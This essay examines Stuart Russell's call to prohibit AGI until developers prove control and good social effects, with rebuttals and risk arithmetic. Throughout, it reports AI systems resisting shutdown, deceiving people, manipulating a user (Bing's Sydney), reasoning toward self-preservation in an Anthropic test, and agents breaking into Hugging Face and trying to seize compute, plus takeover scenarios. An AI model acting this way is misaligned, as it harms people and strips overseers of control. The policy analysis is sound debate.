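# Should artificial general intelligence wait until it can be controlled? The conditions proposed and the case for and against them

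## What the proposal says and how Russell came to it

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. He holds that companies should not develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, until they can show that people will keep control of it and that its effects on society will be good. He stated this most plainly in a World Economic Forum podcast interview released in August 2023. The host asked whether companies should be pursuing AGI at all, and Russell answered that they should not "unless they already have a solution" for retaining control and making the social impact positive. He compared going ahead without one to running nuclear power on uncontained explosions because nobody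 had worked out how to keep the reaction inside the reactor.

The proposal therefore sets two requirements. Under the control condition, developers must show before development goes further that people will retain control. Under the societal condition, they must give reasonable assurance that the effects on society will be good. Russell has written much about control but rather little about what would satisfy the societal condition.

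### The terms

Russell uses "AGI" and "general-purpose AI" interchangeably. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), which he submitted to a US Senate forum that December, defines both as AI systems that "match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension". Consciousness is not one of those dimensions. Russell remarks in a footnote that a chess program beats a human player through its competence, and the same goes for AI in general.

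Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Russell expects little distance between AGI and superintelligence. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that there will be no single moment when machines overtake people, because machine abilities are very uneven (a search engine has a good memory but cannot plan, and a chess program is the reverse). By the time machines are general, he expects their speed and memory to have already put them far ahead in many areas. If he is right, a condition on AGI and a condition on superintelligence would apply to nearly the same systems. For anyone who expects a long period of merely human-level machines, the two conditions are separate proposals.

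Control is people's lasting ability to correct, redirect or switch off an AI system, including one more capable than they are. Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. A system can behave badly while people still control it. In 2023 "Sydney", the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, repeatedly urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife for it, even after he tried to change the subject. Microsoft stopped this by limiting conversations to five prompts.

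There are also three kinds of stop, which public argument often confuses. A pause halts development for a fixed time, a ban halts it permanently, and a conditional prohibition halts it until developers meet stated requirements. Russell proposes the third. If nobody can ever meet the requirements, a conditional prohibition works as a ban, and Russell accepts that consequence. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), his written testimony of that July, he says that providers in other regulated industries have to show that their products meet the safety criteria, and adds: "If that's not possible, so be it."

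### The standard model and the King Midas problem

Russell's worry begins with how engineers have built AI for most of its history. He calls this approach the standard model, a phrase he borrows from physics. People supply an objective, and the machine picks actions that can be expected to achieve it. The objective may be checkmate, a destination in a navigation app, or a numerical reward whose total a learning program tries to maximise over time. On this view, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions serve the objective, whether or not the objective is sensible.

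King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. In the King Midas problem, people make the same mistake with a machine. They leave something they care about out of the objective, and the machine pursues the objective as written. Russell's usual example is the recommender system, the program that chooses what a social media user sees next. A company sets it to maximise clicks, which it can do by showing people what they like, but also by gradually changing them into users whose clicks are easier to predict. People with extreme views are probably more predictable, so the program pushes its users towards the extremes, though nobody at the company asked for that.

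The evidence for this story is weaker than its frequent use suggests. In his July testimony, Russell supports it with theoretical analysis, simulations and "common sense", and complains that the platforms' secrecy rules out the large experiments that would test it. The story still illustrates how the mechanism would work.

A recommender system can do little to stop its owner from switching it off, but a far more capable machine with a fixed objective might be able to. It would have reason to prevent interference, acquire resources and, where necessary, deceive people about its intentions, because all of these help with almost any objective. Russell's argument assumes only that the machine is very competent and that people cannot write down everything they want. The machine need not be malicious or conscious. Alan Turing concluded in a 1951 lecture in Manchester that "at some stage therefore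 we should have to expect the machines to take control." Russell believes Turing had fixed, badly chosen objectives in mind, but in the passage Russell quotes, Turing speaks only of machines outstripping "our feeble powers", so the explanation based on objectives is Russell's addition.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't quite fit this picture. Their developers train them to predict the next word of human text and don't write in objectives such as "win the argument". Russell thinks this makes matters worse. People write with aims, such as to persuade, to sell, or to get someone to marry them. A program that learns to imitate their writing may pick up those aims, and its makers cannot find out which. He treats this as a reasonable assumption rather than an established fact, and in the World Economic Forum interview he allows that Sydney's behaviour could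 have other explanations.

### From a new design to a barrier

Russell spent the first half of his career making foundational contributions to AI, according to Time. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) sets out the control problem at length but rejects a ban on AI research for two reasons, both quoted in The Next Web's review, *Human Compatible* (2020). A ban would throw away "a golden opportunity to improve the human condition", and it would fail in practice because "we don't know in advance which ideas and equations to ban". He instead proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences but which are uncertain what those preferences are, and so have a reason to ask and to defer. Assistance games are the formal version of this idea. Three years after the book, in *If We Succeed*, he still describes the momentum behind AI as apparently unstoppable.

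The change came in the spring of 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which Russell signed. The letter calls on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories do not act quickly. Its governing principle is that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, and that the larger the possible effects, the more confident they should be. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, to ensure that systems following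 them are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

Both of Russell's conditions are already in that principle. This is not surprising, since the Future of Life Institute's staff consulted him when they wrote the letter, according to the Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Oddly, the principle has no end date, but the pause the letter requests does. Russell told an interviewer that May, in Business Today's *'We do not understand how these systems work’*, that "six months is not enough" and that the point was to develop guidelines that a system has to satisfy. The letter asks only for a pause, although its reasoning supports a conditional prohibition, and most of the public argument was about the pause.

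His two Senate texts of 2023 drop the timetable, and his view becomes firmer between them. In July he writes that further development towards AGI, given the current state of safety and weak technical understanding, "is likely to lead to unacceptable risk". In December he repeats the sentence but writes that it "presents an unacceptable risk". The July testimony offers a long list of regulatory measures, whereas the December statement concentrates on one principle, that developers must rigorously demonstrate to regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of aircraft and medicines must.

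Russell acknowledges that "safe" is too general and ill-defined to serve as a requirement. As a minimum, he asks developers to prove that a system will not cross certain red lines, meaning behaviours it must never exhibit, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. He also says that a system that passes may still do harm.

The next text is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and they set two requirements for lifting it:

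1. scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and
2. the public must be firmly behind the project ("strong public buy-in").

SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reports that the statement appeared on 22 October 2025. Its title gives the target as AGI, a wider class than the superintelligence the signatories named. The Institute's own descriptions of superintelligence also differ. The statement's web page describes it as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release says "most", a standard that a system might meet much earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, a sympathetic reader, interprets the text narrowly in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, as ruling out actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence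 about, under anything like present conditions.

Russell commented on the proposal in the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the copy on the Institute's website is dated some months after the launch). "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he says. He presents it as a demand for "adequate safety measures", made because the people building the technology themselves see a serious risk that it will wipe out humanity. That is a fair description of a conditional prohibition, but it is milder than the text he signed, because "adequate safety measures" is a weaker condition than a broad scientific consensus and he does not mention public consent.

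Two months later, he was much more forceful in a newspaper interview. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, reports him comparing AGI to an aeroplane that carries all of humanity, takes off untested and never lands. Russell puts the acceptable chance of extinction at between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and concludes that present systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Judging by the article's other figures, that multiplier understates his case, perhaps by mistake. The lowest estimate that Whitworth lists from the head of an AI company is 10 per cent, which is ten million times the laxer of Russell's two limits.

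By September 2026 the heads of some AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, were themselves talking about slowing down. Russell told NDTV that this was like a driver heading for a cliff at 60 miles an hour and now proposing to go 40. He wants "a barrier across the track", which a developer may cross only after demonstrating that its system has the necessary safety properties. He added that Amodei asks for the same thing in his essay on the subject, if it is read properly.

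Russell's position has changed less since 2019 than it appears. He rejected a ban on research into ideas and equations then, and has since backed a condition on particular systems. The condition in the 2023 letter could at least be tied to something countable, because very few organisations can carry out the largest training runs and the amount of computation is a rough proxy for a model's power. The benefits he did not want to lose in 2019 remain available once developers meet the condition. But he did not know in 2019 which equations to ban, and a similar difficulty remains with systems. In July 2023 he told the Senate that nobody knows how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, or how to identify the earlier systems that would lead to them.

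Russell's view of how soon AGI might arrive has changed more than his principles. In 2022 he denied that AGI was close. In December 2025 he told Whitworth that language models might have reached a plateau. In November 2026, according to Mint, he told a conference audience that AGI was one to four years away, and cited an OpenAI system's recent results in mathematics.

### The position as five claims

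1. **AGI can be built, and it would be more powerful than the people who build it.** The date matters for urgency and not for the claim itself. A reader who thinks AGI impossible can accept the rest of the list at no cost, because the condition would never bind anyone.

2. **Nobody can yet show how to keep control of such a system, and a loss of control would be permanent.** Permanence does much of the work here. People ordinarily make technology safe by learning from accidents, and Russell's view is that this accident leaves nobody in a position to learn.

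3. **The burden of proof falls on the developer.** If the developer cannot show that people will keep control, it may not proceed, even when nobody can show that the system is dangerous. How strong the proof must be varies a good deal between his texts: "absolute certainty" in the Senate documents, one chance in 100 million or less in the Whitworth interview, "adequate" measures in the comment of 2025.

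4. **Control is not enough, because the effects on society must also be good.** An obedient AGI could still take over most paid work. Russell told CNN (2023) that people might come to depend on AI and lose the incentive to learn. Yet in the July testimony he sets these matters aside as not directly related to regulation, and he told Whitworth that nobody he asks can describe how a good life alongside superintelligent machines would work. It is the least developed of the five claims, and a reader can reject it and keep the other four.

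5. **Developers can eventually meet the control condition, by building AI differently.** Russell says of a system both superintelligent and safe that "it can be done", along a "long, narrow, difficult" path that the industry is not following. He contrasts himself here with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who in his description see no way to do it. Someone who accepts claims 2 and 3 and sides with them on this one has arrived at a ban.

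### Must building wait, or only release?

Russell's texts are inconsistent on this point, and anyone who wanted to turn the proposal into law would need to settle it first.

| Date | Text | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, pause letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Business Today, interview | Deployment of models more powerful than those already released |
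| July 2023 | Russell, Senate testimony | Deployment or sale |
| August 2023 | World Economic Forum, interview | Development of AGI |
| December 2023 | Russell, Senate statement | Release, although "further development" is itself an unacceptable risk |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, Statement | Development of superintelligence |
| September 2026 | NDTV, interview | Release, and for systems that could escape control, building |

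The clearest case is the pause letter, whose text concerns training and does not mention release. Russell, whom the Institute consulted on the wording, described it to Business Today as a halt on deployment and to the World Economic Forum as a pause on "development and release". In the NDTV interview he asks for preconditions "for allowing an AI system to be released", modelled on those for aeroplanes and medicines, and then, within a few minutes, for cast-iron guarantees that a system over which people would lose control "cannot be built, let alone deployed".

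These are consistent if Russell wants one rule for releasing any AI system and another for building the few that might escape control. He probably means this, though he never says so. The second rule would be hard to apply since, as he admits, nobody can yet say which systems might escape control.

The comparison with aircraft also favours the weaker rule. An aeroplane that fails its inspection harms no one while it stays in the hangar, but a machine that can copy itself or break into other computers may do so from inside its maker's premises before it is released. As an example, Russell told NDTV that OpenAI's systems had broken into another company, Hugging Face, and had also tried to take over OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. A rule that applies only at release would protect customers from bad products, but the proof in claim 3 has to come earlier, while the system is still in the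 laboratory, to guard against the permanent loss of control in claim 2.

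## The argument for requiring proof of safety first

Russell's first three claims contain most of an argument, but they lack a date and a moral rule, and the conclusion needs both. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI may arrive soon, possibly before anyone knows how to control it.
2. No known method would keep people in control of such a system.
3. If people lost control they might never regain it, and everyone would bear the loss.
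4. Anyone who exposes everyone to a risk like that must first show that it is acceptably small.
5. So those who want to build AGI must show that it is safe before they build it.

The first three premises are factual and fairly modest, but the conclusion depends most on the fourth, which is moral. A reader who doesn't accept the fourth could accept the other three and ask only for more safety research or closer monitoring.

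### Whether AGI is too distant to matter

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, gives the general case for the first premise, that nothing limits AI to human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can sometimes give a program ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Within a year, programs for the board game Go went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest every time. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this jump is weak evidence about science or politics.

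Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 essay, that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. To defeat the premise, a critic therefore has to show that AGI will arrive later than a working method of control, not just that it is far off.

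Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who for years led AI research at Facebook, objects more specifically that language models are the wrong kind of system to reach human-level intelligence, however large they get. Most specialists seem to have shared his doubts at the start of 2025. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27 per cent agreed that existing methods could produce it, and 42 per cent thought it too far away to be worth worrying about.

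Results since then have weakened both objections. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a year of great leaps in AI's autonomy, cyberattack skills and ability to speed up AI research. Late in 2026, NDTV reported that an Anthropic researcher had used Claude, the company's model, to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Russell, who had thought a year earlier that language models might have plateaued, told the channel that AI systems are already better at mathematics than all mathematics professors.

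None of this refutes LeCun, because mathematics offers clean problems whose answers a system can check, while much of science needs a laboratory. But the premise is only that AGI *may* come soon. A critic who denies that now must be more confident about the limits of present methods than the last two years of forecasts, including Russell's, can justify. And if LeCun is right that AGI needs a different design, the condition would apply to a design that safety researchers have had even less time to study.

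### Control, and whether losing it would be permanent

The best evidence for the second premise comes from people who would gain by denying it. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said in September 2026 that the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board that week. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A month later, former insiders testified before the New York City Council. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports a former OpenAI researcher's warning that today's safety fixes may be "duct tape that will fall off later".

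These admissions of ignorance are not evidence that control is impossible. A method shown to work on more capable systems would disprove the premise.

LeCun has raised another objection to this argument, that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that a machine needs no such instinct, because it cannot achieve any objective once somebody has switched it off. He also claims experimental support. In pre-trial testimony from December 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that current systems "are willing to let human beings die rather than have themselves be switched off". The magazine suggests that he was referring to an Anthropic experiment. Anthropic's researchers designed that scenario to leave the model few other options, so it shows that a model can reason its way to self-preservation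 under pressure. This gives Russell's reply some support, but it falls well short of showing the "very strong self-preservation instinct" he described to NDTV.

On the third premise, Russell told NDTV that people could lose control quickly or slowly. In the fast version, a machine decides that people threaten it and kills them by some means they may not understand. His examples include blocking the sun's radiation for a few days and removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. A sceptic can fairly object that he doesn't explain how a machine would do either.

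In the slow version, offices, universities and governments hand one task after another to machines, people's own abilities weaken, and they depend on the machines more. This is easier to believe than the fast version and easier to reverse, at least early on. But the demand for proof before building is aimed mainly at the fast version and fits the slow one badly. A system could pass every safety test before release and still take part in a gradual handover, because each step is somebody's reasonable decision.

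### Nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines

Russell's first argument for the fourth premise appeals to consent. In The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he accuses governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". People may take large risks with their own lives, as mountaineers do, but few would let a stranger take the same risk with theirs. The obvious reply is that delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as patients whom AGI might have cured.

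He also argues that society already follows the rule for nuclear power, aviation and medicines.

A reactor's designers estimate how often an accident would damage the core. They list the events that could start one, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, trace each event through the safety systems that should stop it, and multiply the failure rates. Adding up all the paths gives a yearly frequency of core damage. They then estimate how often radioactive material would escape and whom it would harm. NRC (1997), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper, uses an objective of one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years, and adds that in practice the staff had not stated how confident they were in such numbers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives the same figure as one that new reactor designs must meet.

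*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter limit for aircraft makers of one in a billion per flight-hour. Makers of medicines run trials on small and then larger groups of people, and the regulator weighs benefit against harm for a particular kind of patient. It may therefore approve a cancer drug with side effects that it would never accept in a headache pill. Russell groups the three industries together, but only nuclear power and aviation offer a precedent for a fixed ceiling on risk.

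All three support placing the burden on the developer, but they are less helpful in explaining how an AI developer could meet it. Reactor engineers know what melts and at what temperature. Russell himself told the Senate that AI once resembled aeronautics and nuclear engineering in this respect, when people built it from components they understood, and that deep learning changed this. Training now makes quintillions of small adjustments to a network whose inner workings remain largely impossible to understand. Without a list of the ways a system can fail, an engineer cannot multiply the probabilities along each path to failure. Those probabilities are also missing, since failure rates for pumps and valves come from decades of operation, and an accident that ends humanity would leave no record for anyone to consult.

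Regulators in other industries also learned from accidents. The United States began to require proof of a medicine's safety before sale in 1938, a year after an antibacterial syrup made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people. Gilman reports in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that Russell estimates Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost about a trillion dollars in today's money, though other countries could learn from it. Russell also told Gilman that the head of one AI company considers a disaster on that scale the best case, because nothing less would make governments act. Russell wants governments to require proof of safety before such a disaster happens, but no other industry has set a precedent for that.

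*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) adds that AI can spread faster than nuclear technology. Fission needs rare materials and large plants, whereas a model can be copied cheaply once anyone releases its weights, the numbers that make it up. After that, a regulator can't recall every copy the way it can ground a type of aircraft.

In 2026 the US government briefly regulated AI, but it acted after a model's release instead of requiring proof of safety first. Gilman writes that the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because of the model's cyberattack abilities, then lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Russell told him that the White House had begun to discuss with the companies a regime like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale.

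An accident from which nobody recovers is a stronger reason to require proof of safety beforehand than any danger posed by a reactor or medicine, so the comparison supports premise 4 more strongly than Russell needs. But it supports his remedy less than he suggests, because the other industries could supply the proof by drawing on their understanding of their machines and their records of past failures.

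### One in 100 million a year

Russell put a number on "acceptably small" in his December 2025 testimony, saying that the extinction risk people would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", as PC Gamer reports. He was an expert witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI while running a competitor, and his rate was $5,000 an hour, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). His public statements before and since have been similar, so the fee probably had little effect on what he said.

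He reaches the number in two ways. In the pre-trial testimony, he compared it to the background risk from asteroids, and an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs does hit Earth roughly once in 100 million years. He told Whitworth that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, extinction should be ten to a hundred times rarer.

Russell's nuclear starting point is a thousand times stricter than the American objective for core damage, which is one in 10,000 a year. He may have in mind a European limit, or a limit for large releases of radiation. His conclusion would still hold if he had started from the American figure. Making that figure ten times stricter, as he did with his own, gives a limit of one in 100,000 a year, and current estimates of the risk are about a thousand times higher.

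Axios reports that Hubinger estimates the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. If the chance over the decade is exactly 10 per cent and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk *r* satisfies (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *r* is about 1.05 per cent. That is a little over a million times as high as one in 100 million.

| Risk | Limit or estimate |
|---|---|
| Core damage, per reactor per year (NRC objective) | 1 in 10,000 |
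| Nuclear meltdown, per year (limit as Russell quotes it) | 1 in 10 million |
| Aircraft, per flight-hour (Ziosi and colleagues) | 1 in a billion |
| Human extinction, per year (Russell's limit) | 1 in 100 million |
| Human extinction, per year (10 per cent spread over ten years) | about 1 in 100 |

Russell's multiples vary, mostly because he does not always divide the risk by the number of years. The "100,000 to a million" he gave Whitworth is about right if he meant a yearly limit and spread a 10 per cent risk over between ten and a hundred years, which is a more plausible explanation than a mistake.

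Two months later, in Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), Russell says that the industry is "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". He had just mentioned a nuclear limit of one in ten million, but fifty million times that is a probability of five, which is impossible. The multiple fits a total risk of 10 to 50 per cent set against a *yearly* limit of one in 100 million. A better figure to quote for the gap is a million, with the assumption of ten years stated.

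Russell's limit, a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million, amounts to 80 expected deaths a year in a population of eight billion. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year. If only the expected death toll mattered, an AGI that saved a few hundred lives a year would justify more risk than Russell allows. His supporters can answer that extinction would also prevent future generations from living, and that nobody has consented to the risk. The case for such a strict limit depends on those two considerations, so readers who give them little weight will want a looser one.

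AI companies mostly name capabilities that would trigger extra safeguards, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, without giving a number for how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 8 per cent for defining its risk tolerance, and recommends that it state the maximum risk it accepts in terms of probability and severity. Russell told NDTV that governments should set this maximum instead, for each type of consequence.

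### Where the 10 per cent comes from

Unlike the limit, which is a choice, the 10 per cent is supposed to be an estimate, and it is poorly supported. Lawyers asked Russell whether there is any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on extinction from AGI. "I can't say where the other widely quoted risk estimates come from," he answered, as quoted by PC Gamer. He gave the example of the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25 per cent, which he could explain only as a best guess.

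The same person's estimates can also change a great deal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists estimates from Dan Hendrycks, who drafted a Californian AI safety bill, of 20 per cent in 2021 and 80 per cent in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has said 10 per cent within 20 years and, in April 2024, more than 50 per cent, according to MIRI. The estimates also measure different things. Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent is for something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which includes misuse by people and states, so comparing it with a limit on extinction exaggerates the gap. Axios explains that, inside the laboratories, 10 per cent can simply be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

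Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, states the complaint more formally. Analysts often define risk as R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable that is. In the extinction debate, everyone is exposed, but the hazard is specified only as "AI", which could mean almost anything. He thinks people who discuss the end of humanity owe their readers more precision. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, went further in a 2024 essay and argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by counting craters, but AI has no record of past cases and no accepted theory from which to calculate.

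This weakens the slogan that AI is a million times too dangerous, but it has little effect on the argument for proof first. If the true risk were a thousand times smaller than Hubinger's estimate, it would still be a thousand times Russell's limit. More importantly, the four premises contain no percentages and require only that nobody can show the risk to be small. Gioino reports that at the New York hearing, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big it was.

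Some critics think the numbers are marketing, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Anthropic's researchers were making such claims weeks before a stock-market flotation that could value the company at $2 trillion. In 2023, Ng similarly accused large companies of playing up the risk of extinction to bring in regulation that would burden their smaller rivals.

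The motive is real, but it cannot account for everyone who gives the warning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that many signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the 2023 declaration that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war, are experts independent of industry. Companies also stop giving the warning when it hurts them. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* recounts how OpenAI's lawyers, trying to keep Russell out of the Musk trial, called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative", although the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the same declaration. That episode is a good reason to discount what companies say about risk, whether they stress it or play it down, and to want evidence from them that outsiders can check, which premise 4 demands.

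### AI as a normal technology

The most developed alternative to Russell's view is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and to spread about as slowly. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, and users and institutions take decades to reorganise around the products. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to change the buildings' layout and how people worked. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

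This challenges premises 2 and 3. If AI spreads slowly, people will meet its failures one at a time and correct them. On this view, operators can control a machine without getting its aims right by restricting its access, monitoring it and cutting it off, much as they do with other software and with untrustworthy staff. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, meaning stronger defences against cyberattack and disease, better incident reporting, and many independent developers. They oppose restricting who may build AI, because that would concentrate it among a few developers and leave society exposed if those developers fail.

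They have since narrowed the claim. In a guide to the essay published in September 2025, they explain that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. That November they wrote a joint statement with members of the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superhuman AI arriving within a few years and possibly escaping control. Both sides agreed that no one has solved the problem of giving AI the right aims, and that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it were developed and deployed in the near future. This leaves them much less to dispute with Russell, because his condition applies to AGI and he could accept most of their programme for anything short of it.

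People still disagree about whether slow adoption protects anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that involved no customers. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not protect against that kind of laboratory accident. Hugging Face did recover, and the companies learned something from the break-in, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but their approach works as long as accidents stay that size.

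### Whether precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a general objection to rules like premise 4. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids an activity until someone proves it harmless, gives no guidance because banning the activity also creates risks, so the principle, applied consistently, forbids the ban too. For example, banning a pesticide may cause hunger, and blocking a reactor may mean burning more coal.

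Arguments for caution about AI can be too broad. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, observes that horseshoe crabs have survived for 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans already endanger themselves after 300,000. He concludes that even a well-behaved AGI would carry the same danger, and that we therefore have a duty of caution. If this reasoning were enough to shift the burden of proof, almost every invention would have to be proven safe first.

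Russell's premises apply only where the leading builders of a technology themselves expect a serious chance of disaster, where someone can describe how it would happen, and where nobody could undo it. Sunstein allows for such cases by accepting a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also count the costs of the precaution.

Safety can sometimes be proved in advance. When people feared that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years. That argument met the burden of proof without an accident record, but nobody has found a comparable one for AGI.

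### Why experts disagree

Field found that opinions about AI risk fall into two groups. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving one, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. The other sees advanced AI as an agent that will come to protect itself. On a five-point scale of agreement with "we can always just turn off our AIs", academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29.

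The respondents who worried least also knew the safety literature least. Sixty-three per cent of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", Russell's point that machines with very different objectives would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, or had heard only the name. Field concludes that ignorance of such ideas keeps concern low, but it could equally be that people who find the subject unconvincing don't read about it. The percentages are a rough guide at best, because only a tenth of the 1,090 people Field invited took part, and only ten of those who did were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme.

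The survey suggests that the disagreement is mainly about premises 2 and 3. Forty-three per cent thought that people overstate the catastrophic risks, yet 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so some respondents must hold both views. Asked when people should build AGI, 42 per cent chose "eventually, but not soon" and 7 per cent "never", while about half wanted it soon or as fast as possible.

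## Weighing the cost of waiting

If AGI is delayed, people may die whom better medicine would have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76 per cent of everyone alive. Nobody knows how many of those deaths a superintelligent AI could prevent, but if it could prevent most of them, a one-year delay would mean tens of millions more deaths. Delay also means lost economic growth. If AI raised yearly growth from 2 to 10 per cent, starting a year late would leave output about 7 per cent lower in each later year.

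Philosophers and economists have used formal models to weigh these losses against the risk of catastrophe. A reader can use such a model to see what they would have to believe for a delay to be worthwhile, but not to learn whether AGI would be safe.

### Russian roulette or surgery

The most detailed case for speed comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread worry about AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The surgery may kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill them without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which he notes Russell and others have used.

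Bostrom asks only what would be best for people alive now, which he calls the person-affecting perspective. The impersonal perspective also counts everyone who might be born later.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years and the median age a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, and 1 ÷ 0.0007 is roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it lengthens the average life when

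(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving the average person 60 more, the break-even would be 33 per cent. In an interview on The a16z Show, released on 19 November 2026, Bostrom put the figure at 1,200 to 1,400 years and called it "a quite conservative lower bound". IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that he offers no clinical evidence, in the interview or the paper, that people could live that long.

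The calculation also treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so he tries a version in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. This lowers the simple break-even only from 97 per cent to 93. This valuation still looks rather bold, because someone who held it, and cared equally about near and distant years, would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years.

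### What a year's delay has to buy

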